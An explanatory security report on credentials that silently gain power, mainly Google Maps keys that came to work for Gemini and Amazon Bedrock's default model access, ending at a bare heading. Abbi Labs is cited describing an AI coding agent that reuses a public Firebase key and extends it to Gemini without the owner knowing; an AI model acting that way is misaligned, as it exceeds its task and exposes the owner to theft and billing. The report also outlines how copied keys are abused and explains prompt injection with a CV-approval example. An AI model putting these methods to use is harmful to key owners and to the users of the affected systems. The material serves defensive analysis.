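# When new AI capabilities silently widen what existing keys and accounts can do

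## How a credential gains power when nobody edits it

Programs use credentials such as API keys, passwords and access tokens to prove on whose behalf they are calling an online service. People usually create a credential for one job and then leave it unchanged, often for years. Meanwhile, the provider keeps adding products. In 2025 and 2026, many of these were AI models, which cost money with every use, and AI agents, which can read data and act on it. An old credential may work for the new products too. For example, keys that website owners had published to show Google Maps on their pages began to give access to Gemini, Google's AI model, as Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* for Truffle Security.

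Silent privilege expansion happens when a credential becomes able to do more, though its owner did not request the change and was not clearly told about it. A privilege here is permission to do something on a computer system.

### Identity, permission and agents

A credential is anything that proves to a service who is calling. Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorization determines what the caller may do. Computer scientists have distinguished the two since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to certain information. A hotel clerk authenticates a guest by checking her passport, then authorizes her by giving her a card that opens only room 214.

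An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer or project to serve and bill, and many keys do little more than that. According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, a standard key ties a request to a project but does not identify a principal, meaning the person, program or account to which a system grants permissions. Google's permission system therefore cannot check whether the caller is allowed to make the request. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it with any API that accepts keys, unless the owner has restricted it. A standard Google key barely meets the definitions collected in *credential*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a credential binds an identity to something its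 holder possesses.

Cloud providers offer finer control through identity and access management (IAM) policies, which are sets of rules for which identity may do what to which resource. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each action's name combines a service and an operation, such as `s3:GetObject` for fetching a file from the storage service S3. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* (2025) describes how a wildcard, as in `s3:*`, covers every action S3 offers. A permission written as "everything" or with a wildcard is a broad grant.

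An access token lets an app act for a user, and the token's scope limits what the app may do. On the code-hosting site GitHub, scopes give an app no permissions that the user doesn't already have, according to the site's *Scopes for OAuth apps* (OAuth is a standard that lets users authorize apps to act for them).

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, running commands or using accounts. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to query a database. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model discover and call tools automatically. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

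Agents have their own weakness, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application. He writes that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. Both reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts what comes next.

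### Effective authority

The effective authority of a credential is everything it can do at a given moment, as opposed to what its owner created it for. Write S(t) for the set of actions that the service offers its customer at time t, and R(t) for the set of actions that the credential's rules permit at time t. The effective authority is the overlap of the two:

A(t) = S(t) ∩ R(t)

An action is in A(t) only if the rules permit it and the service offers it. A(t) can therefore grow when the service starts to offer an action that the rules already permit, or when the rules start to permit an action that the service already offers. A broad grant matters so much because R(t) may contain actions nobody has built yet.

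Suppose a bicycle shop's cloud project contains three services in March: maps, address lookup and translation. The shop puts a key on its website so that customers can see a map of how to get there, and the key is allowed to use "everything in this project". In June, an employee who wants help with product descriptions adds a fourth service, a language model that can generate text, accept file uploads and read the uploaded files.

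| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the project | 3 | 4 |
| Actions on offer | 5 | 8 |
| Actions open to a key for "everything in this project" | 5 | 8 |
| Actions open to a key for "maps only" | 2 | 2 |

The employee asked for a language model, and the key on the shop's website gained access to it without anyone requesting that. Any visitor who copies the key can now generate text at the shop's expense and read whatever the employee has uploaded, which might be a price list or a supplier's contract.

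The string and the rule did not change between March and June, so a review of recently changed keys would miss this one. Google records when each key was created and last updated, and according to its *API Key Management and Security*, the two times match if nobody has ever updated the key. The shop's rule is realistic, since unrestricted Google keys could call any Google API enabled in their project. Users can no longer create such keys in Google's web console, but they still can through the command line or direct API calls.

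When a credential's power depends on several rules, a change to any of them can change what it can do. A GitHub token, for example, can do only what both its owner's permissions and its own scopes allow. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* says that a scope for administering an organization has no effect if the token belongs to a user who is not one of the organization's owners. So if the organization later makes that user an owner, the scope takes effect, and an app the user connected long ago can administer the organization.

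### Five routes

A credential can become more dangerous without an edit by its owner in at least five ways:

1. A new service or operation falls under a broad grant.
2. The provider removes an activation step, a separate action that an owner had to take before a capability would work at all.
3. Someone puts a new capability behind an old interface.
4. The permissions stay as they were, but an AI agent now uses them.
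5. The spending limit rises.

The bicycle shop's key gained power because its original grant was broad. Providers themselves warn about such grants. In *Create or update Azure custom roles using the Azure portal*, a guide to permissions in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft notes that a wildcard covering the actions for exporting cost data would include any export permissions it might add later. It recommends listing actions one by one because future permissions may be unwanted. Azure also lets an administrator exclude actions from a wildcard, for example by granting every export action except deletion, but this blocks only the action named. If Microsoft added an "overwrite" action for exports next year, the role would include it.

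The provider can also add permissions directly. AWS writes ready-made "managed policies" that customers can attach to their users and programs but cannot change. When AWS adds a permission to one of these policies, every identity with that policy gets it. AWS does not remove permissions from them, because doing so could break what customers have built. Some additions are minor. According to Amazon's log, the company added a permission to list recent message transfers in its message-queue service in June 2023, and another to list a queue's tags in June 2024. Additions can also be more significant, since the launch of a new service is one of the times AWS is most likely to update a managed policy. Agents can gain abilities in a similar way through MCP. If the operator of a tool server adds a tool, an agent connected to that server can discover and call it, unless the agent's software first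 asks a person to approve.

An activation step protects an account even when its rules are far too permissive. The rules may have allowed a capability for years, but the service does not offer it to that customer until someone accepts the terms or enables it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has a forgotten word, "prescript", for something very close: a rule that someone must follow before access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A capability with an activation step is default-off, meaning it is unavailable until the owner enables it, while one without the step is default-on and works until the owner disables it. Providers have a commercial reason to prefer default-on, because some customers give up at every extra step. But default-on also makes the dormant permissions in all accounts take effect on the same day.

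Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the oldest documented example of a new capability behind an old interface. It happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Later the staff wanted the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, so they gave it a licence to write to its own directory, where the statistics file was kept. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

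Hardy could find no mistake in the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct when its programmers wrote it. In his words, it "became wrong" when the staff added the licence. To notice this in advance, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare first patched the problem with a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities in the technical sense, unforgeable tickets that each name a file and permit the holder to write to it. The customer supplies a ticket for the output file and the staff supply one for the statistics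 file, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

A definition of effective authority has to cover the effects of actions as well as their names. Customers could name an output file both before and after the licence, so a list of action names would show no growth, even though the effect of the action grew. Similarly, if a help-desk chat window that used to return stored answers now passes each message to an agent that can create accounts, the only permission on the list is still "send a message". Hardy's story suggests that trouble is likely wherever a company gives new powers to a program that strangers can already send requests to, even if the old program's code is sound.

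When an agent takes over permissions that a person already had, A(t) stays the same, however one counts. An office worker may have had the right to delete any file in a shared folder for ten years and never have used it. An agent working under her account has the same right, but it can act hundreds of times while she is at lunch, and it may be reading documents that outsiders wrote. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that, unlike Tymshare's compiler, it may have no complete fix. Once such a system can call tools, a prompt injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker those tools directly. Official work on the subject is at an early stage. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on how organizations should identify and authorize agents, and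 the project page, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has since listed it as still soliciting comments.

Raising a spending limit also increases the harm a stolen key can cause, even though its permissions stay the same. Suppose the bicycle shop has a hard spending cap of $50 a month, after which the service stops serving requests. A thief who copies the key can cost the shop up to $50 a month. If the cap rises to $5,000, the same key with the same eight actions can cost a hundred times as much. A budget alert would not limit the loss, because it only sends a message.

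So the last two routes change the risk much more than they change the permission list. An audit comparing permissions before and after would correctly find no change. It would not cover who picks the next action, how fast, on whose suggestion, or how much money can go out before something stops it.

### Creep, theft and misconfiguration

Security teams have long known about privilege creep, in which an employee changes jobs inside a company, receives the permissions for each new post and never loses the old ones. The employee's account, like the bicycle shop's key, can then do more than anyone intends. But somebody granted each of those permissions, and the records show who and when, so a team can find the problem by reading the history of changes. When the service itself expands what a credential can do, that history contains no record of the expansion.

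Theft changes who holds a credential without changing what it can do, but the theft becomes more serious if the credential later gains power. A thief can do whatever the key allows on the day they use it, which may be much more than it allowed on the day it leaked. An owner may therefore have reasonably dismissed an old leak and still be in trouble later.

It is harder to separate a credential that gains power from one that was misconfigured. A misconfigured credential had the wrong settings from the start, and a key for "everything in this project" fits that description. Leon argues that the order of events matters for the Google keys, because the key was harmless when the developer published it and became dangerous later without a warning. Both descriptions can be true of the same key. How much the owner is to blame depends on what the owner could have done at the time and what the provider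 advised. Sometimes no narrower setting exists. GitHub's documentation on authorizing apps states that its scopes cannot grant read-only access to source code, so an app that only needs to read a private repository has to ask for more access than it needs, and even a careful user can only accept or refuse.

### Two principles from 1975

The argument that the shop's key was too broad from the beginning rests on least privilege, a principle from the same 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer interactions to audit when something goes wrong. Two of the five routes should not widen a narrow credential. New services should leave it unaffected, as they did the "maps only" key, and so should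 the removal of an activation step for a product it never had permission to use. Least privilege helps less when a new capability appears behind an old interface, because the one narrow permission then allows more. For agents, the principle suggests a separate credential, since a person's job nearly always needs more permissions than the single task she hands over.

The other principle is fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. A system should start from no access and list the conditions under which it allows some, rather than start from access and list what to refuse. They prefer the first approach because its mistakes are easier to notice. If someone makes an error in a list of permissions, the system refuses a legitimate request and the user soon complains. An error in a list of exclusions allows a request that should have failed, and nobody notices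 because ordinary users do not try things they are not supposed to do. This suggests that owners will learn of silent privilege expansion late and from outside, through a bill or a stranger's report, since the website's map keeps working.

Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also thought that changes in authorization over time mattered at least as much as the permissions at any one moment. For example, to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever access file X, one checks whether he has access now, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. Every change this check considers is an edit to somebody's permissions. In March, the same check on the bicycle shop's key shows that only the owner can change its permissions, and she has no plans to do so. By June the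 key allows three more actions, even though she hasn't edited it.

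## Google Maps keys that became Gemini keys

A website that shows a Google map includes an API key in its page source, where anyone can read it, and the visitor's browser sends the key to Google with each request for the map. Google intended this. It told developers in its Maps instructions to paste the key directly into their HTML, and it stated in a security checklist for Firebase, its platform for building apps, that API keys are not secrets. According to Leon, Google gave such advice for more than a decade.

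The advice made sense while a key mainly showed Google which project to bill. If a project contained only maps, a stranger who copied the key could only load maps at the owner's expense. Owners could also restrict a key in two ways. An API restriction lists the Google services the key may call, and an application restriction lists the websites, apps or internet addresses that may use it. Application restrictions are weak for websites because Google checks a header in which the sender names the page the request came from, and a script can put any page's address there.

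Both restrictions were optional, and Google's console created new keys as "Unrestricted". The console displayed a warning about unauthorized use, but the key worked even if its owner ignored the warning.

When Google launched the Gemini API, which its console lists as the "Generative Language API", it used the same type of key as Google Maps. In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Leonid Yankulin, who works in developer relations at Google, describes a Gemini key as "a standard Google API key behind the scenes". Maps, Firebase and Gemini keys all began with the letters AIza, and nobody could tell from the string what a key was for.

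Someone did have to enable Gemini in each project. In Leon's example, a developer enables it for an internal prototype, three years after the company put a Maps key on its website. The Maps key then works for Gemini too. Google shows the developer no warning about existing keys, asks for no confirmation and emails nobody. Her change applies to the whole project, but she is thinking about the prototype. She may never have heard of the key on the website, and the colleague who published it has no part in her decision.

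### What a stranger could do with the key

Using such a key takes no special skill. A stranger copies it from the page's source and adds it to a web request for the list of files in the project's Gemini storage. Google's server returns the code 200 (success) and the list if the key has access, or 403 (forbidden) if it doesn't. The same method works for cached content, such as a long manual or a set of customer records, which a developer stores so that the model does not have to process it again for every question.

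It is less clear how much of a file the stranger could obtain. In late August 2026, Google added a note to its documentation that users can download only files a model has generated, not files they have uploaded, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' running log of changes to Google's developer pages. But people upload files to Gemini so that the model can read them, so a stranger with the key could probably ask the model for a summary or a transcript.

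The stranger can also run the model on the owner's account, which Leon estimated could cost a single victim thousands of dollars a day. Google limits how many requests a project can make, so a stranger who sends enough can also use up the quota and stop the owner's Gemini features from working.

### The scan of the web

Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 TiB of web pages. It found 2,863 live Google keys that also worked for Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, international recruiting firms and Google itself. Common Crawl holds only part of the web, so the true number was probably higher.

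The best evidence in the study is Google's own key, which was in the source of a public website for a Google product. Copies in the Internet Archive showed that it had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The page's code did not use an AI model. Leon's team used the key to request the list of available Gemini models, a test Google had confirmed was within its rules, and received the list.

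That request is deliberately harmless, and its success shows only that someone had enabled Gemini in the key's project and that Gemini accepted the key. It does not show whether anyone had abused the key or whether the project contained private files, because a project with no files also returns a list of models. It may not even prove that the key can run a model. *Account restricted to AQ. tokens*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a newer kind of Gemini key that listed the models normally but failed on every attempt to generate text or images. That looks like a fault specific to the newer keys, but it shows that Google can accept a key for listing models and reject it for running them.

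Leon says developers originally deployed the 2,863 keys for services like Maps, but he gives a dated history only for Google's key. Some of the others may have had access to Gemini from the day their owners published them.

### Keys in mobile apps

Anyone can unpack an Android app and read the text inside it, so keys in apps are about as public as keys on websites. *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access*, by the mobile security company Quokka, reports Google keys in 39.5% of 250,000 apps, or almost 99,000. Those apps contain a little over 35,000 different keys, so many apps must share a key. The app count includes every Google key, whether or not it works for Gemini, so it is better read as an upper limit on the number of exposed apps in that sample.

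CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* gives a much smaller number, based on a better test. CloudSEK, also a security company, searched the 10,000 most-installed Android apps for keys and tried them on Gemini. It found 32 that worked, in 22 apps, including the hotel-booking app OYO, the shopping app Taobao and Google Pay for Business. If popular apps contain Google keys about as often as the apps in Quokka's sample, around one in 180 apps with a Google key had one that worked for Gemini. This is a rough guess because the two samples differ.

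The 22 apps have more than 500 million installs together, but that total is a poor measure of how many people had data within reach, since most users of a hotel app have probably never sent anything to Gemini through it. In at least one app, ELSA Speak, which teaches English pronunciation, the researchers accessed audio files that users had uploaded, according to *Hardcoded Android Keys Opened Gemini to Anyone on the Wire*, a summary of the findings by the security vendor PointGuard AI.

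### How Google changed its mind

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. The researchers objected and sent examples of keys from Google's own websites. By December 1, the report was getting attention inside the company. On December 2, Google changed its classification from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised the severity and asked for the full list of 2,863 keys.

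Ten days later Google said it had an internal system for discovering leaked keys and had started to block exposed keys from Gemini. It promised to fix the root cause before the researchers went public. On January 13, 2026 it classified the problem as "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ". The label refers to reading data in one service, although most of the damage victims have since reported was financial. Google was still working on the root cause on February 2. The usual 90-day period for keeping a vulnerability private ended on February 19, and Leon published later that month without having seen a finished fix.

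Google therefore moved from one reading of the case to the other in less than two months, with no new facts about how the keys worked. It seems to have changed its assessment because it discovered that its own staff had published such keys.

### Escalation or misconfiguration

Google's first answer is defensible. Google offered restrictions and displayed a warning, but the owners left their keys unrestricted. When someone on the customer's side then enabled Gemini, those settings allowed the keys to work with it too.

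Leon calls it an escalation because of Google's design as well as the order of events. Google could have avoided the problem by using one kind of key for publishing and another for keeping secret. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a similar reaction, commenting that people who do not know about the shared keys can very easily turn on Gemini billing for a key that is already public.

The order of events settles some of this, because the same unrestricted key can have quite different histories:

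| Order of events | Did the key gain power after publication? | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| The owner publishes a Maps key, then a colleague enables Gemini | Yes, without an edit to the key | Silent privilege expansion |
| A colleague enables Gemini, then the owner creates and publishes a Maps key | No | Unsafe default |
| A developer puts a key made for Gemini into a public page | No | Ordinary leak |
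| Someone adds Gemini to the list of services a public key may call | Yes, through an edit | Misconfiguration |

Google's own key belongs in the first row because it was public before the Gemini API existed. Leon slightly overstates the case when he writes that it gained access "without any developer intervention". By his own explanation, someone or something must have enabled Gemini in that project, although nobody had to change the key itself.

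"Escalation" is the better word for keys in the first row. Their setting was too broad from the start, but an owner who read Google's warning about unauthorized use in 2021 would reasonably have pictured someone else's website showing maps at her expense. She couldn't have weighed the risk of a product Google hadn't released. For keys in the second row, Google's default still deserves most of the blame, but those keys never gained new abilities, and a careful owner could have checked what her key could do before publishing it.

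A scan cannot show which row applies to a key, because the keys look identical from outside. To find out, the owner has to compare when the key went public with when someone enabled Gemini.

### The keys that Firebase creates

Firebase restricts the keys it creates automatically, but according to Yankulin they can still call 24 APIs, including the databases Datastore and Firestore and a service for administering Cloud SQL, another Google database product. He notes that someone who uses Firebase only to host a website will probably not need most of them. The list doesn't cover services that Google has yet to create, but if a colleague later enables one of the 24, the key will work for it without being edited.

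A Firebase web key identifies the project and the app. It does not by itself let a stranger read the owner's Firebase database, because separate Security Rules control who may read or write the data. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) explains that Google still regards these keys as public. Firebase gives Gemini its own key, restricted to the Gemini API, and Google advises never adding Gemini to a public key's list of allowed APIs.

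Abbi Labs, which scans apps for leaked keys, describes how people end up doing so anyway. A developer asks an AI coding agent to add a feature that uses Gemini. The agent finds the Firebase key in the app's settings, reuses it and adds Gemini to the services the key can access. This change is an edit to the key, so it belongs in the last row of the table, but the owner may be as unaware of it as the owner of an old Maps key was.

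### The bills

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) collects three reports from people who received large bills in the months after the disclosure. PointGuard AI also lists three, one of which is almost certainly among Truffle Security's.

| Amount | Victim | Source of the report |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | A developer | Message in Truffle Security's community Slack |
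| About $128,000 | A Japanese company | PointGuard AI |
| $82,000 in 48 hours | A developer, or a team in Mexico | Reddit post cited by Truffle Security; PointGuard AI gives $82,314 |
| $15,400 | A developer working alone | PointGuard AI |
| $10,000 | Owner of a small business in Canada | Email to Truffle Security |

These are mostly victims' own accounts, passed on by companies that sell security products. They give the amounts charged, but the victims could have paid less if Google cancelled part of a bill. They also don't show that the keys were originally Maps or Firebase keys. Truffle Security describes the $82,000 case as the theft of a "Gemini API key", so that one may have been an ordinary leak.

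A bill of $82,000 in 48 hours averages about $41,000 a day, well above the "thousands" that Leon had predicted. Google's advice on Gemini keys recommends billing alerts, but when charges grow by about $1,700 an hour, an alert helps only if somebody reads it at once. Thieves can also sell the access they steal, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for access to models.

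### The repair

Google's first fix, in December 2025, covered only keys it knew were exposed, including those on Truffle Security's list. Google then required API restrictions on new keys created in its web console, but neither measure protected old keys that nobody had reported.

On May 7, 2026, Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that had been dormant for "an extended period". Google does not define "dormant" or say how long the period is. If "dormant" means no traffic of any kind, the block missed the typical Maps key, which the browser sends to Google every time someone opens the page containing the map.

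Google closed the route on June 19, when Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted standard keys. A Maps key that its owner had never restricted still worked for Maps but no longer for Gemini, even if a colleague enabled Gemini in the same project the next day. Google changed only which keys Gemini accepts, not the permissions of the old keys, so an unrestricted key still works for the other APIs in its project. Abbi Labs points out that this includes APIs the owner enables later.

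Google announced the June change on its developer forum and told owners to either restrict the existing key to the Gemini API or create a new key. The first option is right for a key that only ever called Gemini, but it would be a bad mistake for a key on a public website, because the map would stop working and the key in the page's source would remain valid for Gemini. In its full documentation, Google tells owners of keys shared with other services to list those services, leave Gemini off the list and create a separate key for it. But when Google reposted the announcement after June 19, it repeated the two options and linked to the documentation for more detail.

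The larger change is a new type of key, the authorization key or "auth key", which starts with AQ instead of AIza. Each one belongs to a service account, an identity that Google Cloud gives to a program rather than a person. Unlike requests made with a standard key, those made with an auth key run under the service account's identity, so Google's permission system can check what that account may do. Auth keys work only for Gemini by default, and Google says it can quickly block any it finds leaked. Since May 28, every new key from Google AI Studio, the company's website for Gemini developers, has been an auth key.

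An auth key is still a string that anyone can copy, and a thief who has one can act as the service account until Google or the owner stops it. Google tells owners to treat the key like a password and never to put it in a web page or mobile app. Google's usage figures for service accounts do not include requests made with auth keys, so an administrator who checks those figures for suspicious activity will not see the use of a stolen key.

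### The September deadline

Google also planned to have Gemini reject all standard keys in September 2026, even those with restrictions. Owners had to switch to auth keys before then to avoid an interruption.

It probably did not happen on schedule. The deadline was still in Google's documentation in mid-September, when the company updated the page with the May 28 date. On September 26, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google had removed the notice and the instruction to migrate by then. Google does not appear to have announced a new date or given a reason. Abbi Labs updated its guide on November 29 using Google's documentation, and the guide mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys. It tells developers whose Gemini requests have started failing to restrict the key or create a new one. That advice would make little sense if Gemini now rejected restricted standard keys too.

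The delay matters less for old Maps keys than for Gemini keys, because a public Maps key without restrictions has not worked for Gemini since June. Standard keys that developers still use for Gemini do not identify the caller and take much longer to shut off.

Most of the problems users reported came from the new keys. In *AQ. key 401 ACCESS_TOKEN_TYPE_UNSUPPORTED*, a developer writes that Gemini rejected every auth key on the account, for both text generation and file uploads, although billing, the API and the restriction were set up correctly. According to the error message, the requests needed an OAuth access token, which is a different kind of credential. Other users wanted the old key format back because AI Studio no longer created it. In the thread *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, Google's staff replied that they were investigating, asked which tools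 people were using and pointed them to a form for compatibility problems. New complaints about the same error still appeared in November. Google has not connected these complaints to the missing deadline, though it would be awkward to force every developer onto the new keys while they fail for some.

A later fix covers apps that call Gemini directly from a phone or browser through Firebase AI Logic. Firebase's App Check requires evidence that a request comes from the genuine app and not from a script with a copied key. Firebase announced that it would enforce App Check from November 2, 2026 on all AI Logic projects that had not already turned it on, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026). Older app versions without the check will lose access to Gemini, so developers can postpone enforcement until January 21, 2027, but their projects remain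 open to abuse in the meantime.

### Deleted keys that still work

An owner who discovers a public Gemini key will usually delete it. Google's console then displays a message that the key "can no longer be used to make API requests." But Leon's later study for the security company Aikido, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, showed that deleted keys still work for several minutes.

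His team created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. They ran ten trials over two days. Deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23. A deletion takes effect gradually across Google's servers, so whether a request succeeds depends partly on which server receives it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The researchers repeated the test from machines in three regions, and the deleted keys worked less often from Southeast Asia than from Europe or the eastern United States, for reasons they could not determine from outside.

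A thief could send requests much faster than the researchers did, so 23 minutes may not be the worst case. At the rate of the $82,000 bill, 23 minutes of requests would cost about $650. The files are probably the greater worry, because a thief could go through them in far less than 23 minutes.

The delay was the same for keys restricted to Maps or to BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, so it comes from the type of key, not from Gemini. Auth keys stopped working after about one minute, and the separate keys that programs use to sign in as service accounts stopped after about five seconds, so Google can evidently cancel some credentials faster than standard API keys. It still closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Leon understood the reason to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. He recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deletion and watching the key's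 traffic during that time. Traffic is harder to interpret after a deletion because Google's console groups requests from all of a project's deleted keys under the label "UNKNOWN". Requests from a thief still trying the stolen key therefore look the same as requests from a forgotten program still using an old one.

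## Model access switched on by default at Amazon

With the Google keys, someone on the customer's side had to enable Gemini first. Amazon removed that step. Until October 15, 2025, customers had to activate AI models one at a time before anyone in their account could use them. Since then, most models have been available by default.

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that runs models from Amazon and from other companies, such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A program sends a request that names a model, and AWS bills the customer's account. The change applies to Bedrock's "serverless" models, which customers can call without renting or managing machines.

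### Two steps before October 2025

AWS's *Grant Users Permissions to Use Amazon Bedrock and Generative AI Features*, a guide to one of its other AI products, describes the old procedure. Someone first had to open the Bedrock console and request access to a model for the whole account. An administrator then had to give each user or program an IAM permission to run it. If either step was missing, Bedrock refused to run the model.

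Activating a model required a separate permission, `PutFoundationModelEntitlement`. A company could let a whole department use Bedrock while letting only two or three people choose which models the account had. Those people controlled S(t), the actions available, while the IAM policies set R(t), the actions permitted.

### What AWS changed

AWS first tried default access on two models. On August 19, 2025, it opened OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b to all Bedrock users without activation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025) also announced, in its second paragraph, that existing models would follow "soon" and that all new serverless models would launch with default access. Customers who read it had eight weeks' notice of the broader change, but no date for it.

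AWS made the general change on October 15, announcing it in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). The change applied to every commercial region where Bedrock was available, and AWS retired the console's Model Access page in those regions. The page remains in GovCloud, AWS's separate regions for US government work, where customers still activate models manually.

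AWS retired the activation permission too. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, policy statements that contain it "no longer have an effect." If a company had denied the permission to everyone except its procurement team, the rule would still be in its policies, where an auditor could read it, but it would no longer restrict anybody.

To keep a third-party model off, account owners need a policy that denies its use. Deleting the account's agreement for the model is not enough, because AWS's *Request access to models* warns that the next request for the model creates a new agreement.

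### Who gained authority

The effect on a given credential depends on its IAM permissions. Take one of Amazon's own Nova models, which nobody in the account had activated before October 15:

| Identity | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Could activate the model, then run it | Can run it | One step fewer |
| Allowed every Bedrock action (`bedrock:*`) | Could activate the model, then run it | Can run it | One step fewer |
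| Allowed to run any model, but not to activate one | Could not run it | Can run it | The model |
| Limited to a different, named model | Could not run it | Cannot run it | None |
| No Bedrock permission | Could not run it | Cannot run it | None |

The identity with `bedrock:*` already had permission to activate models, so it gained less from the change than it might seem. Saltzer and Schroeder's check covers whether a user could ever access a file, either directly or by changing the rules first. For this identity, the result would have been the same before and after the change.

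The third row is a real case of silent privilege expansion. For example, a retailer might have had a program that sorted customer emails with one cheap model. The program's developer allowed it to run any model, written as `*`, which seemed harmless because the account had activated only one. The program could not activate others. On October 15, its credential would have gained access to many more models, though neither the developer nor the retailer had edited anything.

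An identity limited to a named model gains access only if the account had never activated that model. The last row is the easiest to overlook, since "available by default" sounds as if it includes everyone. In *Bedrock IAM Permissions Help*, a customer who had heard that models were now available by default asks on AWS's support forum why external users still get errors. According to the error message, no policy allowed the user to run Claude Haiku 4.5.

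### The Marketplace check and Anthropic's form

Two checks remain for some models. The first applies to models that AWS sells through AWS Marketplace, its store for other companies' software. When someone in an account first calls one of these models, Bedrock subscribes the account in the background, but only if the caller has permission to make Marketplace subscriptions. Models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Meta, Qwen and OpenAI don't need a subscription. A week later, on October 22, AWS updated its post about the change to cover the Marketplace permissions.

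This check has two gaps. Setting up the subscription can take up to 15 minutes, and AWS notes that requests may succeed during that time, so a caller without the permission may be able to use the model for a few minutes before Bedrock starts refusing requests. After one successful subscription, any user or program in the account that is allowed to run the model can do so without any Marketplace permission. An administrator who briefly tries a new model on the console's test page therefore also makes it available to the email-sorting program. The old activation also applied to the whole account, but trying a model did not trigger it.

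A customer who calls a third-party model also accepts its licence. If an organization's lawyers need to read the licence first, AWS advises blocking the model until they have reviewed the terms.

The second check is a form that Anthropic requires before a customer first uses its Claude models. It asks for the intended use and a website, or a GitHub profile in place of the website if the customer is a student. AWS grants access immediately after a successful submission, so the form works more like a registration than a review.

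Many companies divide their work among several AWS accounts and join them in an organization with one management account. If someone submits Anthropic's form from the management account, the approval extends to all the other accounts, whose owners may not know that anyone submitted it. Each account still has its own Marketplace check.

Anthropic's form also does not apply to `bedrock-mantle`, a second way of calling Bedrock's models, which AWS added on December 3, 2025. It accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so that customers can move existing programs to Bedrock with few changes.

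### A policy that Amazon edits

AWS prepared for the change by editing AmazonBedrockFullAccess, its managed policy for people who administer Bedrock. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* dates the edit to October 7, 2025, and gives its purpose as enabling access to all serverless models by default. A separate AWS list of policy changes dates the same edit to July 14, so the date is uncertain.

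An older copy of the policy, in Code Climate's *udondan/iam-floyd*, already allowed `bedrock:*` but contained no Marketplace permissions. The current version also lets its holders subscribe to Marketplace products and view or cancel subscriptions, as long as the request comes through Bedrock. AWS almost certainly added these permissions in the 2025 edit, because without them the policy's holders could not have used Marketplace models by default.

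As a result, two employees with the same permissions in 2024 could have different ones by the end of 2025. Suppose one has a policy her company wrote that allows only `bedrock:*`, and the other has AWS's policy. Both call a Marketplace model that nobody in their account has used. The first employee's subscription fails, and she soon gets an error. The second employee's call succeeds, and the account now has a subscription its owner never ordered. Here both R(t) and S(t) grew.

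AWS can reasonably argue that a customer who attaches a policy called "FullAccess" has asked for any new features Bedrock adds. That argument is less convincing for the power to buy other companies' products, even if only through Bedrock.

The reply is even weaker for AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess, which AWS created on June 29, 2025. The policy had reached its eighth version by April 9, 2026, according to AWS's *AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess*. That version lets users run models through `bedrock-mantle`, a service that opened five months after AWS created the policy. A customer who chose this limited policy in July 2025 to avoid `bedrock:*` now has users with access to that service.

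### Blocked models and allowed models

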